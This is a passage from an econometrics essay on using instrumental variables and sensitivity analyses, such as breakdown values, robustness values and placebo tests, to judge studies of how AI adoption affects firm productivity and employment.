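Five instruments now give a ratio of 0.50 and four give 0.20, which is still the true effect. The median, the fifth of the nine ratios, is 0.50, and so is the mode.

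| Estimator | Original table | With five indices |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal weights | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mode, narrow bandwidth | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| sisVIVE, light penalty | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive Lasso | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hard thresholding | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Confidence interval method | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| MR-Egger | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The pooled estimate, which involves no screening for invalid instruments, is now the closest to the truth. The check on the majority rule also fails. It flagged a problem in the original table, but here five of nine instruments agree, so the rule appears to hold, and a researcher would discard the four valid instruments with more confidence than before.

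The direct effects in rows 5 to 9 are all 0.3 times the first stage. As in the digital maturity example, this happens when every instrument reflects a single trait that raises adoption and also affects the outcome by other routes. Exposure indices could easily share such a trait, since each imperfectly measures how much of an occupation is desk work. Estimates from a precise index and a crude one would then have the same error, 0.30 here. Adding indices would only enlarge the group that gives the wrong estimate, and a larger sample would bring the estimates in that group closer together.

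The AI exposure indices in use have a lot in common. Most start from O\*NET, an American database that lists 19,281 tasks across nearly 900 occupations, according to Dominski and colleagues. Many also use the Eloundou scoring rules. Henseke applied those rules to tasks from an international survey of adult skills instead, and found the same pattern in adoption as with the original scores. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other indices, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13% with each one.

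This agreement is good evidence that the indices measure the same feature of occupations and that the payroll result does not depend on one team's scoring. It provides almost no evidence about whether that feature affects jobs only through AI. Even an index built from separate data would have this problem if it ranked accountants above carpenters, because accountants are also more likely to work from home, which could affect their jobs independently of AI.

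Indices can disagree for reasons that have little to do with validity. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) built ten versions of an index that combines the Eloundou scores with records of how people in each occupation use AI. They changed only the source of those records, using different releases of data on Claude and data from Microsoft's Copilot. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. With Claude data, it also changed sign when they replaced consumers' conversations with those of business customers.

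The estimates differ because each product has a different mix of users. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of American jobs. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the records to match the workforce, the estimates shrank by 42 to 93%. If a researcher applied an estimator that relies on the largest group of similar estimates to all ten versions, the result would probably reflect whichever kind of user supplied the most versions.

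Henseke, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Lambert and Schindler use none of the estimators that tolerate invalid instruments. Apfel's work on immigration and Chinese imports shows how to apply them to this kind of data, and Henseke's instrument could be split similarly into one for each of about ten broad occupations. But few manual workers use AI, so most of the strong instruments would be those for managers, professionals, technicians and clerks. Many people in these jobs can work from home, so the largest group of matching estimates would probably share the flaw that Henseke's home working control revealed.

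## What can be done with a single doubtful instrument

Most studies that use an instrument have only one. Cinelli and Hazlett, in *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, cite a count across 16 economics journals in which 80% of instrumental variable regressions used a single instrument. One instrument gives only one ratio estimate, so methods that take the median of several estimates or look for a group of similar ones can't be used. MR-GENIUS and the curvature method can still be used, but only with an unusual first stage.

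The alternative is to bring in outside information about the direct effect, which researchers rarely do formally. According to Cinelli and Hazlett, only one of the 27 instrument papers in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 included a formal sensitivity analysis for unobserved variables. In two leading sociology journals, none of 34 papers published between 2004 and 2022 did.

### Assuming a range for the direct effect

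*Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) lets the researcher assume a range for the direct effect, π, instead of setting it to zero.

In the lottery example from the first section, the subsidy raised adoption by 25 percentage points and growth by 1 point, and winning firms also got a free visit from a business adviser. Suppose the growth figure has a standard error of 0.2 points, the first stage is known exactly, and earlier trials of business advice make the researcher confident that one visit adds between 0 and 0.5 points to growth. For each value of π in that range, the researcher subtracts π from the reduced form, divides by the first stage, and calculates a confidence interval.

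| Assumed direct effect (points) | Estimated effect of AI, (1 − π) ÷ 0.25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The final answer is the union of all these intervals, 0.4 to 5.6 points. If the true direct effect lies in the assumed range, the union contains the true effect of AI at least 95% of the time.

Allowing a wider range for π widens the union more when the first stage is weaker. In the version of the example where the subsidy raised adoption by only 5 points and growth by 0.6 points, the same range for π gives a union of −5.8 to 19.8, which is too wide to be useful.

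Conley and colleagues also offer versions that treat some values of π as more likely than others. If the researcher's belief about the direct effect follows a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.125, the interval narrows to 1.2 to 4.8. They tried their methods on retirement saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling. In two of the three cases, the results remained informative after a substantial relaxation of the exclusion restriction.

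A researcher who knows only the sign of the direct effect can still put a limit on the effect of AI. If the adviser cannot have hurt anybody, 4 points is an upper limit on that effect, apart from sampling error. The same applies to the Japanese study that used young chief executives as an instrument. If they also improve their firms in other ways, its estimate of 2.4 points is also an upper limit.

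The obvious difficulty is where the range comes from. A researcher who wants a positive result can choose a narrow one.

### The breakdown value

One way around this is to calculate the breakdown value, the size of direct effect that would overturn the conclusion. In the lottery example, the 95% interval for the reduced form is 0.61 to 1.39 points, so the estimated effect of AI stops being statistically significant once the adviser's visit adds 0.61 points to growth. The estimate falls to zero only if the visit adds the full 1 point. Readers can then decide whether one visit could plausibly add 0.61 points when firms in losing towns grew by 2%.

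A stronger conclusion has a lower breakdown value. If the claim is that AI adds at least 1 point to an adopter's growth, a 1-point effect accounts for 0.25 points of the reduced form (1 × 0.25), so the breakdown value is 0.61 − 0.25 = 0.36.

The breakdown value for the claim that AI has some effect does not depend on the first stage. Cinelli and Hazlett prove more generally that, when testing whether an effect is zero, the instrumental-variable estimate is exactly as sensitive as the reduced form. We can therefore calculate this breakdown value even for studies that have no adoption data.

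In the Stanford payroll study, the gap in young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6. The breakdown value is 17.9 − 1.96 × 3.6 = 10.8 points, so something other than AI would have had to open a gap of about 11 points after November 2022 for the 95% interval to reach zero. The same gap had already moved by about 13 points as the pandemic boom ended, so a swing of that size is clearly possible, but a rival explanation needs another cause with nearly as large an effect. With all three of the study's controls, the interval already includes zero, so the breakdown value is zero.

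### A group that the instrument cannot move

The direct effect is easier to estimate if some firms or people cannot respond to the instrument. Their first stage is zero, so if the instrument is valid, their reduced form should be zero too. Economists call this the zero-first-stage test.

van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, trace the idea to a dispute over a well-known study of schooling and earnings. The study used a person's quarter of birth as an instrument for education, because school-leaving laws kept children born at some times of year in school for longer. Two other economists, John Bound and David Jaeger, looked at men born in the nineteenth century, whom those laws did not affect. Their earnings also varied with quarter of birth, so it probably affects earnings by other routes.

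This kind of test can only reject an instrument or fail to reject it. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld also use the result to correct the estimate. They take the reduced form in the group with no first stage as an estimate of π and put it into the method of Conley and colleagues.

Suppose security rules bar defense contractors from using AI, but contractors in winning towns still get the adviser's visit and grow 0.5 points faster than contractors in losing towns. AI cannot explain that difference. If the other firms' reduced form is 1 point and their first stage is 0.25, subtracting the 0.5 points gives a corrected AI effect of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.25 = 2 points, which is the true effect.

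*Pleiotropy-robust Mendelian randomization* (2017), an earlier paper by the same pair, uses the method with genetic variants to estimate the effect of education on body mass index in the UK Biobank. Their clearest example is prostate cancer. A researcher could use genetic variants that raise a man's risk of the disease to estimate how it affects general health. Women carry the same variants but have no prostate, so any link between the variants and women's health must be a direct effect.

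### When the two groups differ

The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in the group that cannot respond as in everyone else. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld admit that this assumption is strong and untestable. They think it is most believable when the first stage is zero by construction, as with women and prostate cancer, and least believable when people chose not to respond.

It can fail in the lottery example. Defense contractors work on long government contracts, so better invoicing may do little for them. If the visit adds only 0.1 points to their growth but 0.5 to everyone else's, the corrected estimate is (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.25 = 3.6, which is still almost twice the true effect.

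One of van Kippersluis and Rietveld's examples seems to fail in this way. It estimates the effect of attending a Catholic high school on American students, using Catholic family background as the instrument. The group with no first stage is public school eighth graders, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school. Even in this group, Catholic students were 5.2 percentage points more likely to attend college. Subtracting this from the full sample's reduced form of 6.1 points lowers the estimated effect of a Catholic high school from 41 points to 6, with a standard error of 7.

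The results for the remaining 1,444 students are evidence against the assumption. In this group, a Catholic background raised attendance at Catholic high schools by 44 points, but Catholic students were 1.8 points less likely to attend college. If the direct effect were 5.2 points here as well, the effect of a Catholic high school would be (−1.8 − 5.2) ÷ 0.44, or about −16 points. The same assumption therefore gives an effect of 6 points in one calculation and −16 in the other. A likely reason is that non-Catholic families who choose a private or religious school for eighth grade care a lot about education, so a Catholic background gives no advantage among their children. For high school graduation, the two groups give similar answers.

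With AI, whatever stops a group from adopting may also block the instrument's other channels. Henseke's European study leaves out people who do not use a computer at work. They can hardly use AI on the job, but new accounting software would not affect them either. If they were the test group for an instrument that may also capture general digitalization, their reduced form could be zero even if the instrument had a large direct effect on office workers, and the instrument would wrongly pass the test.

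Earlier years can serve as the test group instead. Exposure failed this test in the payroll study's data from before ChatGPT. Subtracting the earlier direct effect would not make sense there, because the effect was positive in 2020 and had disappeared by late 2022.

The correction also adds the noise in the smaller group's estimate. If there are few defense contractors and their estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.3, the 95% interval for the corrected effect of AI is −0.8 to 4.8. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld use a rule of thumb that allows for only about an eighth of this standard error.

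Sampling error in the estimated direct effect matters in van Kippersluis and Rietveld's second example, which uses data on two million Dutch mothers to study how an additional child affects employment. The instrument is whether the first two children were both boys. The test group is 22,548 mothers from countries with a strong preference for sons, for whom having two boys did not lead to more children. The corrected estimate is that another child lowers employment by 4.9 points, with a reported standard error of 2.1. But the direct effect estimated in the test group has a standard error of 0.8 points. Dividing that by the first stage of 0.065 shows that it contributes about 12 points to the standard error of the corrected estimate. With the full sampling error included, the corrected estimate is far from statistically significant. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld advise against putting much weight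 on the corrected point estimates and describe the procedure as a better-informed sensitivity analysis.

### How strong would a hidden variable have to be?

A single value of π is hard to judge when an instrument may have several hidden causes and side effects. Cinelli and Hazlett instead ask how strongly omitted variables would have to be related to the instrument and the outcome to change a study's conclusion. They measure strength by partial R², the share of a variable's remaining variation that the omitted variables explain after accounting for the controls.

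Two statistics measure how sensitive an estimate is to omitted variables. The robustness value is the share of the variation in both the instrument and the outcome that omitted variables would have to explain to make the estimate statistically insignificant. The extreme robustness value is the share of the variation in the instrument alone that they would have to explain if they also explained all of the remaining variation in the outcome.

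Their example is a 1993 study by the economist David Card of 3,010 American men. Those who grew up near a four-year college had 0.32 more years of schooling and earned 4.2% more. The ratio of these two differences gives an estimated wage increase of 13.2% per year of schooling, compared with 7.5% from an ordinary regression. The robustness value is 0.67% and the extreme robustness value is 0.05%.

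Cinelli and Hazlett judge whether 0.67% is a lot by comparing it with variables in the data. A hidden variable related to college proximity and earnings as strongly as living in a metropolitan area would overturn the result. The documentation for their software package, iv.sensemakr, shows that one as strong as race would too. In either case, the interval for the return to a year of schooling widens from 0.025–0.285 to roughly −0.02 to 0.40. Family wealth or finer differences in location could easily be as strong as these variables.

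If the omitted variables explain the same share, R², of the instrument and the outcome, the estimate is safe only if its t-statistic (the reduced form divided by its standard error) exceeds roughly

1.96 + √n × R² ÷ √(1 − R²)

where n is approximately the number of observations. For omitted variables that explain 1% of each, the threshold is 2.3 with 1,000 observations, 5.1 with 100,000 and 12.0 with a million. Studies of AI that use millions of payroll records or job ads can therefore have tiny standard errors and still be fragile. Even with 100,000 observations and a first-stage F-statistic of 100, omitted variables that explain only 0.1% of the variation in the instrument could be enough to make the first stage insignificant.

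Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a universal threshold. They think confounding that explains 1% of the instrument's variation is hard to rule out in an observational study without rich controls, but that 1% may be large for pleiotropy in a genetic study.

Their measures suit hidden causes better than benefits that come bundled with the instrument. In the lottery example, every winning firm gets the adviser's visit and no losing firm does. The visit therefore explains all the variation in winning and, once winning is accounted for, none of the remaining variation in growth. The formula gives no useful answer in this case, so a range for π works better.

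The standard version of the framework covers the ordinary ratio estimate. Yen (2026), in *Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators*, extends this kind of analysis to the average effect on compliers, using machine learning to handle many controls. In data from an American job training experiment, the program's effects held up for women but were fragile for men.

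### Placebo outcomes

Researchers can also test an instrument on variables that AI could not have changed. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*, reviewed highly cited instrument papers in five leading economics journals. About half reported some test of this kind, and three quarters of those checked whether the instrument predicted a placebo outcome, which is one it should not predict, such as the value of the studied outcome in an earlier year.

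For example, a study of Fox News and voting used the channel's position in the local cable lineup as an instrument, because people watch low-numbered channels more. But cable companies may have given Fox lower numbers in conservative towns. If so, the channel's position should be related to how towns voted in 1996, before Fox could have influenced them.

A placebo outcome has to match the particular threat to validity. Firms' growth before the lottery would show whether officials had favored towns with faster-growing businesses. It would not detect the adviser's influence, because the visits came later, so the instrument would pass this test even though the ratio estimate is twice the true effect. A better placebo outcome for that threat would be whether firms renegotiated their rent, which an adviser might suggest but AI licenses would hardly affect.

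The placebo must also be related to the instrument only through the suspected problem. Applications for AI subsidies would be a bad choice in the lottery example, because winning and losing firms differ in them by design. Danieli and colleagues warn that even a suitable placebo can fail if the regression has the wrong form, such as a straight-line relationship with firm size when the true one is curved.

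About a quarter of the papers that ran such tests used a placebo instrument instead, a variable that resembles the instrument but does not affect the treatment. A study of American food aid and conflict used wheat production as its instrument. Orange production can serve as the placebo because weather affects both crops but the US does not send oranges as aid. If orange production predicts conflict, weather may be affecting conflict directly. But the two harvests move together, so orange production will also predict conflict if wheat production does. Researchers therefore need to control for wheat. Danieli and colleagues found that only 24% of the papers using placebo instruments reported controlling for the original instrument.

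A similar test could check Babina and colleagues' university instrument for the effect of prestige. A firm's ties to universities with strong classics departments would be a reasonable placebo, because they reflect prestige and few firms hire classicists to raise productivity. These ties should not predict growth once the regression includes ties to universities strong in AI.

Gallen and Raymond suggest another warning sign for instruments that many papers have used, which is a large change in the estimated effect when the researcher adds the treatments from the other papers as controls. With terrain as an instrument for AI adoption, those controls might include house prices and segregation. A large change does not make the new estimate right, because the added controls can introduce a bias of their own.

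### What each method asks for

| Method | What the researcher needs to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed range | Limits that contain the true direct effect | A range |
| Breakdown value | How large a direct effect could plausibly be, to interpret the result | A threshold |
| Zero-first-stage test | A group that the instrument cannot move but its side effects can reach | A warning, or none |
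| Zero-first-stage correction | The same, and that the direct effect is equal in both groups | A point estimate, often imprecise |
| Robustness values | How strong hidden variables could be compared with measured ones | A threshold |
| Placebo outcome | A variable that the suspected problem affects and adoption does not | A warning, or none |

Readers can often calculate the breakdown value from a published table, because it requires only the reduced-form estimate and its standard error. This applies to studies of US factories as well as studies of employers who encourage staff to use AI. The other methods require more knowledge of how the instrument came about.

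These methods also work better together. A failed placebo test shows which channel to worry about, though not the size of the direct effect, and a group with no first stage may show how large that channel is. A researcher could then center the assumed range for the direct effect on that group's estimate and make it at least as wide as the estimate's confidence interval. For the defense contractors, that interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1 points. The upper end is above the breakdown value of 0.61, so a careful researcher would not claim that AI raised growth.

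## Firm-level studies of AI and productivity

Some studies observe which companies use AI and link that use to company accounts. Their estimates of the effect on productivity range from a 44% loss to a gain of about 9%. The estimate of a 44% loss relies on a single instrument, and the published tables contain enough detail to calculate its breakdown value.

### American factories in 2021

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) use questions about AI that they helped the US Census Bureau add to its 2021 survey of factory management. The main sample has about 28,500 plants, which average about 170 workers each. Managers reported how much they relied on AI in six functions, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies, such as machine vision. About 23% of American plants used at least some AI. The data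 predate ChatGPT, so the results are about software that learns to predict, inspect and schedule.

McElheran and colleagues combine the answers into an index measured in standard deviations. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10% more value added, but this gap disappears among plants of similar size in the same industry. With further controls for management practices, other software and capital, plants that used more AI had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

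The instrument is based on managers' answers to a question about what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 12% named a lack of AI expertise at the plant, and the instrument equals one for the other 88%. The argument for exclusion is that knowing about AI is different from knowing how to run a factory. Most plant managers had been in the job for more than five years, so their employers probably did not hire them for AI skills. The regressions also control for the share of workers with a degree.

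Plants with no reported lack of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, with a standard error of 0.017, so the first-stage F-statistic is about 23. In the instrumental-variable estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI index lowers total factor productivity by 0.587 log points, or about 44%, and value added per worker by 0.775 log points, or 54%.

### Why the loss looks too large

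The instrument estimate is more than 40 times the ordinary one. McElheran and colleagues suggest two reasons: firms that gain most from AI adopt it whatever their expertise, so the instrument estimate leaves them out, and errors in measuring AI use pull ordinary estimates toward zero. But measurement error cannot explain much of a gap this size. To explain the whole gap, it would have to make up about 98% of the variation in the AI index that remains after the controls.

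The characteristics of the compliers, the plants that moved into the upper half of the AI index because they had no skills gap, could explain more. McElheran and colleagues estimate that about 3% of plants were compliers. Compared with the average plant, compliers had 42% higher odds of belonging to a firm with several plants and 23% higher odds of spending heavily on cloud computing. But they had 60% lower odds of being highly digitalized, and they were less likely to share a site with their firm's headquarters. They may have adopted AI without enough data or support to use it well.

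Even so, the loss is hard to believe. The instrument estimate implies that the two groups of plants differ in productivity by 0.083 × 0.587 = 0.049 log points. If the 3% of plants accounted for the whole difference, each would have lost 1.6 log points, or about 80% of its productivity. The loss per plant would be smaller if the instrument also led existing users to use more AI.

McElheran and colleagues describe their aim as adding to a "collage of evidence" rather than producing a definitive causal estimate. They do not think the 44% figure applies to digitally advanced firms, and they note that only a randomized trial could settle whether the exclusion restriction holds.

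### The breakdown value

A direct effect of −0.049 log points would account for the whole estimate, so AI could have had no effect if plants that did not name missing expertise were 5% less productive for other reasons. A smaller direct effect would remove statistical significance. The published standard errors imply that the reduced form for total factor productivity has a standard error of about 0.016, so the breakdown value is 0.049 − 1.96 × 0.016, or about 0.017. For value added per worker, McElheran and colleagues report a reduced form of −0.064 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives a breakdown value of about 0.029.

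A direct effect of 2% to 5% is quite plausible because of what the instrument measures. Managers cited cost (43%), having no use for AI (28%), a lack of expertise (12%), employee attitudes (9%) or uncertainty about regulation (1%), or reported no barrier (6%). These shares add up to almost 100%, so each manager seems to have given only one answer. A plant whose manager cited cost therefore counts as not lacking expertise, even if nobody there knew anything about AI.

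At least three quarters of the plants that didn't report a lack of expertise used no AI, and many of their managers may never have looked into it. Managers who did report a lack have probably thought about what AI would require, and may be more ambitious about improving their plants in other ways. If so, the 12% of plants that reported a lack would be more productive than the rest with or without AI, and the instrument would have a negative direct effect on productivity.

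The regressions control for a management-practices score, which should remove some of this difference. But McElheran and colleagues cite an estimate that measurement error halves the score's apparent effect on productivity, so the control is incomplete. After correcting for the error, they take one standard deviation of better management to raise productivity by 0.418 log points. At that rate, an unmeasured management gap of 0.12 standard deviations would produce the whole −0.049.

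The instrument may also be partly a result of AI use. Managers who reported no barrier chose an answer that AI was "widely or increasingly used" at the plant because they already used it, and their plants scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on the AI index. If each manager gave one answer, these plants make up about 6% of the group with no reported lack of expertise and would contribute 0.06 × 0.6 ≈ 0.04 to the first stage, nearly half of it.

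### What the checks rule out

McElheran and colleagues first consider the possibility that AI expertise is correlated with general competence. If so, plants that did not report lacking AI expertise should be more productive, but they are less productive. This reply is fair, since a positive direct effect of expertise on productivity would mean that the true loss from AI is larger than 44%. It does not address a negative direct effect.

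Their placebo instrument is whether a plant answered that AI was widely used. They argue that if optimism about AI were driving the results, plants that gave this answer should show unusually high gains. With this instrument, the estimated gain in value added is 0.065 log points per standard deviation of AI (standard error 0.044), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also take the difference between this estimate and the main result as evidence that the barriers question does not mechanically produce losses.

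The placebo can also serve as a second instrument. It gives a ratio estimate of 0.065, compared with −0.775 for the main instrument, a gap of about three standard errors. If AI has the same effect at every plant, at least one of the two instruments is invalid. The gap could also arise because the instruments shift AI use at different plants, but plants that describe AI as widely used differ from others in too many ways for this instrument to be reliable. McElheran and colleagues could make the same comparison with ratio estimates from the answers about cost, employee attitudes and missing uses for AI.

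The most relevant check uses plants whose use of AI the instrument should not affect. Job shops make small batches to order, so AI has little repeated data to learn from. Firms with a single plant are often too small to justify the cost of AI. The table shows the results for these groups and two others, with standard errors in brackets. The reduced-form estimates for continuous-flow and older plants are calculated by multiplying the first stage by the ratio estimate.

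| Plants | First stage | Reduced form (log value added) | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.083 (0.017) | −0.064 (0.018) | −0.775 (0.271) |
| Job shops | −0.020 (0.034) | −0.021 (0.031) | |
| Single-plant firms | −0.015 (0.027) | −0.011 (0.028) | |
| Continuous-flow production | 0.136 (0.031) | −0.054 | −0.394 (0.257) |
| At least 25 years old | 0.068 (0.022) | −0.097 | −1.424 (0.556) |

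In job shops and single-plant firms, the instrument has no detectable effect on AI use or productivity. McElheran and colleagues say a valid instrument would produce this result. But the 95% interval for the reduced form runs from −0.082 to 0.039 in job shops and from −0.067 to 0.045 in single-plant firms. Both intervals include −0.049 and the full sample's −0.064, so the checks cannot exclude a direct effect large enough to explain the entire result. If the two groups did not overlap, combining them would narrow the interval to about −0.057 to 0.025, which still includes −0.049.

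Van Kippersluis and Rietveld propose subtracting the estimate for job shops from the reduced form. Doing so here lowers the estimated loss in value added from 0.775 to about 0.52 log points. With the job shops' sampling error included, the interval for the effect on value added is roughly −1.36 to 0.33. The direct effect may also be smaller in job shops, because a manager's interest in new technology could matter less in a workshop making one-off parts than in a large plant that forecasts its sales.

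Continuous-flow plants, which make a few products in large volumes, have a much larger first stage than average but a slightly smaller reduced form. McElheran and colleagues conclude that AI does less harm where production is predictable. However, a direct effect of the instrument of about −0.05 in every type of plant would also give these plants a smaller ratio estimate, because their first stage is larger. It would not explain the results for older plants, where the reduced form is also larger, but that estimate is imprecise.

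A test on earlier data would be more informative, but McElheran and colleagues do not report one. They assume that essentially no manufacturer used AI in 2012, so if plants that did not report a lack of expertise in 2021 were already 5% less productive in 2012, AI could not be the reason.

### Other results from the same instrument

The same instrument also gives estimates for jobs, profits and management. One standard deviation more AI appears to cut a plant's employment by about 43% and its annual profits by $11.3 million, when the average plant earned about $11 million. The employment estimate comes from a difference of under 5% between plants that reported a lack of expertise and plants that did not. The second group could easily have been 5% smaller before using any AI.

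McElheran and colleagues find that the productivity loss is concentrated in older plants. AI appears to lower the management score in these plants by about 0.8 standard deviations relative to its effect in younger plants. They argue that new systems displaced practices such as reviewing targets with frontline workers, and that this explains about half of the older plants' productivity loss. But if managers who see no use for AI also run less structured plants, the same regression would show a lower management score even if AI had no effect on it.

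They also estimate that AI at a firm's other plants raises value added per worker by about 40%. They describe the instrument for this as the number of other plants in the firm with no reported lack of expertise. Since 88% of plants are in that category, the instrument mostly measures how many plants the firm has. The listed controls include the plant's employment and whether its firm has several plants, but not how many. Large firms could be more productive for many reasons other than AI.

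McElheran and colleagues' evidence is more believable when they compare each firm with its own past. In a panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms, those that used one standard deviation more AI by 2017 had lost about 2% of their productivity since 2012. This comparison removes permanent differences between firms, such as a cautious owner, but not changes that happened at the same time as adoption, such as a new chief executive.

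The loss in the panel depends on firm age. The published coefficients imply that AI raised productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it in older ones. Firms with one standard deviation more AI grew employment by about 0.8 percentage points more over the whole period from 2017 to 2021, and sales per worker by 0.3 points more. McElheran and colleagues describe this as a J-curve, in which losses come before gains. They accept that the growth figures probably overstate the gains, because the figures cover only firms that survived until 2021.

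### Hiring ties to universities

Babina and colleagues apply their university instrument to listed American firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. For each firm, the instrument is

z = Σ (share of the firm's 2010 technical staff from university u) × (1 if u was strong in AI, 0 otherwise)

Technical staff here means people with a degree in science, engineering or mathematics. A university counts as strong in AI if it ranked in the top 5% by number of AI researchers in at least one year between 2005 and 2009. Some smaller universities with a high share of AI researchers also qualify.

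Between 2012 and 2018, the share of new graduates who went into AI jobs tripled to about 1.5% at the AI-strong universities but stayed under 0.5% elsewhere. Firms also tend to return to the same universities, and on average they hire 18% of their new graduates from a single one.

The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of AI staff, in log points over eight years. Standard errors are in brackets.

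| Outcome | Ordinary regression | Instrument, no state controls | Instrument, with state controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.195 (0.069) | 0.467 (0.137) | 0.317 (0.152) |
| Employment | 0.181 (0.086) | 0.584 (0.194) | 0.330 (0.163) |
| Market value | 0.223 (0.086) | 0.470 (0.172) | 0.360 (0.184) |

Sales and employment rise together, so sales per worker hardly change. The ordinary estimate is 0.013 (standard error 0.022) for sales per worker and −0.003 (standard error 0.037) for total factor productivity. The instrument estimates for productivity are not significant either. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped firms grow by developing new products rather than by making production cheaper.

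Babina and colleagues' best defense of the instrument is a test on earlier growth. The state-controlled sales estimate implies a reduced form of about 0.46 × 0.317 = 0.15 log points. If ties to AI-strong universities identified firms that always grow faster, those firms' sales should also have grown faster between 2000 and 2008. The estimate for those years is −0.032, and its 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.05 excludes a direct effect of 0.15. This check is much more convincing than the zero-first-stage checks in the factory study. Babina and colleagues also show that the firms with the strongest ties did not increase their hiring from these universities between 2005 and 2010, as they might have if they had expected an AI boom.

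The test cannot detect a direct effect that began after 2010. For example, other graduates of the same universities may have helped firms with cloud computing and smartphone apps, which also spread in that decade. The control for ties to universities strong in computer science reduces this problem, but it is a single average for each firm. The sales estimate is only just significant, so allowing for a small direct effect would make it insignificant.

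### Each university as an instrument

The university instrument is a shift-share instrument with shocks of one or zero, so each AI-strong university's share of a firm's technical staff is a separate candidate instrument. Babina and colleagues report that half of the top 20 American universities are AI-strong and that these ten make up a quarter of the AI-strong group, which implies a group of about 40. Researchers could run Apfel's procedure on the 40 or so shares to look for invalid instruments.

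Location is the most obvious reason to doubt some of the shares. Firms hire 38% of their new graduates from universities in their headquarters state, so a share partly reflects where a firm is based. Adding state controls lowers the sales estimate by about a third and the employment estimate by more than 40%, which suggests that location biased the estimates. State controls cannot separate Silicon Valley from the rest of California, though, so Stanford's share is still doubtful. It is also doubtful because firms want Stanford graduates for ordinary software work and for starting new businesses.

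Other shares are doubtful for more specific reasons. New York University's share may identify firms with close links to finance, and the University of Maryland's may identify firms that work for the federal government. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois train many software and robotics engineers whose work may not involve AI. UCLA's share has the same location problem as Stanford's, but for Southern California. These are only suspicions, which could be tested by comparing the ratio estimates.

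Babina and colleagues drop Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Illinois from the instrument one at a time, because these universities have the most AI researchers, and the results do not change. This shows that none of the three drives the estimate on its own. Dropping one university at a time would not reveal a flaw shared by many universities in the instrument, since the others would remain.

The selection methods would probably perform poorly on these data. The combined instrument has a first-stage F-statistic of about 19, and the sample with all controls has only 773 firms. If the instrument were split into about 40 separate shares, most of them would be very weak instruments. The universities are also all strong in AI research, which usually goes with strong computer science, so the largest group of estimates that agree could easily be wrong.

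A simpler and more useful test would compare the ratio estimates from two instruments, one built from the AI-strong universities outside the overall top 50 (about 44% of them) and the other from the more prestigious ones. If the prestigious universities gave a much larger effect, prestige or location would probably be part of the reason.

### The same instrument for jobs

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, also use an instrument based on firms' past hiring from universities, but they study how AI changes the demand for different occupations within a firm. They find that demand for an occupation falls when AI can do more of its tasks on average. The fall is smaller when exposure to AI is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can spend more time on the others. Firms that adopt AI also become more productive and need more labor,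 which offsets the losses in exposed occupations, so the overall effect on employment is modest.

A flaw in the university instrument could bias the estimated effect on a firm's total demand for labor without biasing the comparison between its occupations. Suppose AI cuts jobs in an exposed occupation by 10% relative to other jobs at the same firm but raises the firm's total demand for labor by 4%, so jobs in that occupation fall by about 6%. Suppose also that firms with strong university ties hire 5% more people in every occupation because their graduates write better ordinary software. The comparison between occupations would still give −10%, because the extra hiring is the same for all of them. But the rise in total demand would appear to be 9%, and the occupation would seem to shrink by only about 1%.

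The finding that exposed occupations lose employment relative to others in the same firm is more credible than the finding that overall employment barely changes. The comparison between occupations could still be biased if the graduates' other skills favor some jobs over others. For example, the graduates might also develop ordinary software that replaces the same clerks as AI.

### Installation dates and recent gains

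In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu use records of the technology at each of a firm's sites to identify when it adopted AI, meaning when it installed AI products. Their sample has 2,600 listed, non-financial American firms that filed at least one patent between 2011 and 2021. For each year, they compare firms that first installed AI that year with firms that had not yet installed it. This difference-in-differences design removes permanent differences between firms and changes that affect all firms in a given year.

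After firms adopted AI, their total factor productivity was about 8.87% higher relative to non-adopters. Non-adopters' productivity fell over the same period, so the adopters' own gain was smaller. Acharya and colleagues think adopters may have taken business from non-adopters or affected them in other ways. After accounting for this fall, they estimate that AI added about 0.61% to total productivity in a typical year after adoption.

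The design assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Acharya and colleagues show that patenting increased only after adoption, which supports this assumption. But a firm may install AI as part of a wider reorganization, and the comparison would then attribute the benefits of the whole reorganization to AI.

They therefore reuse the instrument of Babina and colleagues in a control function, which estimates the part of adoption that the instrument does not explain and adds it to the outcome regression as a control. It needs the same exclusion restriction as any other instrument method. Their results on the number and quality of patents remain with the control function, but the 8.87% figure comes from comparing installation dates.

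The exclusion restriction is harder to defend for patents than for sales, since universities with strong research also train good inventors. Babina and colleagues assume that university ties affect firms only through AI staff, while Acharya and colleagues assume that the ties affect firms only through installed AI products. A company that hires AI graduates may file more patents without installing any AI product, so the restriction would fail in the second study even if it held in the first. Gallen and Raymond found the same problem with terrain.

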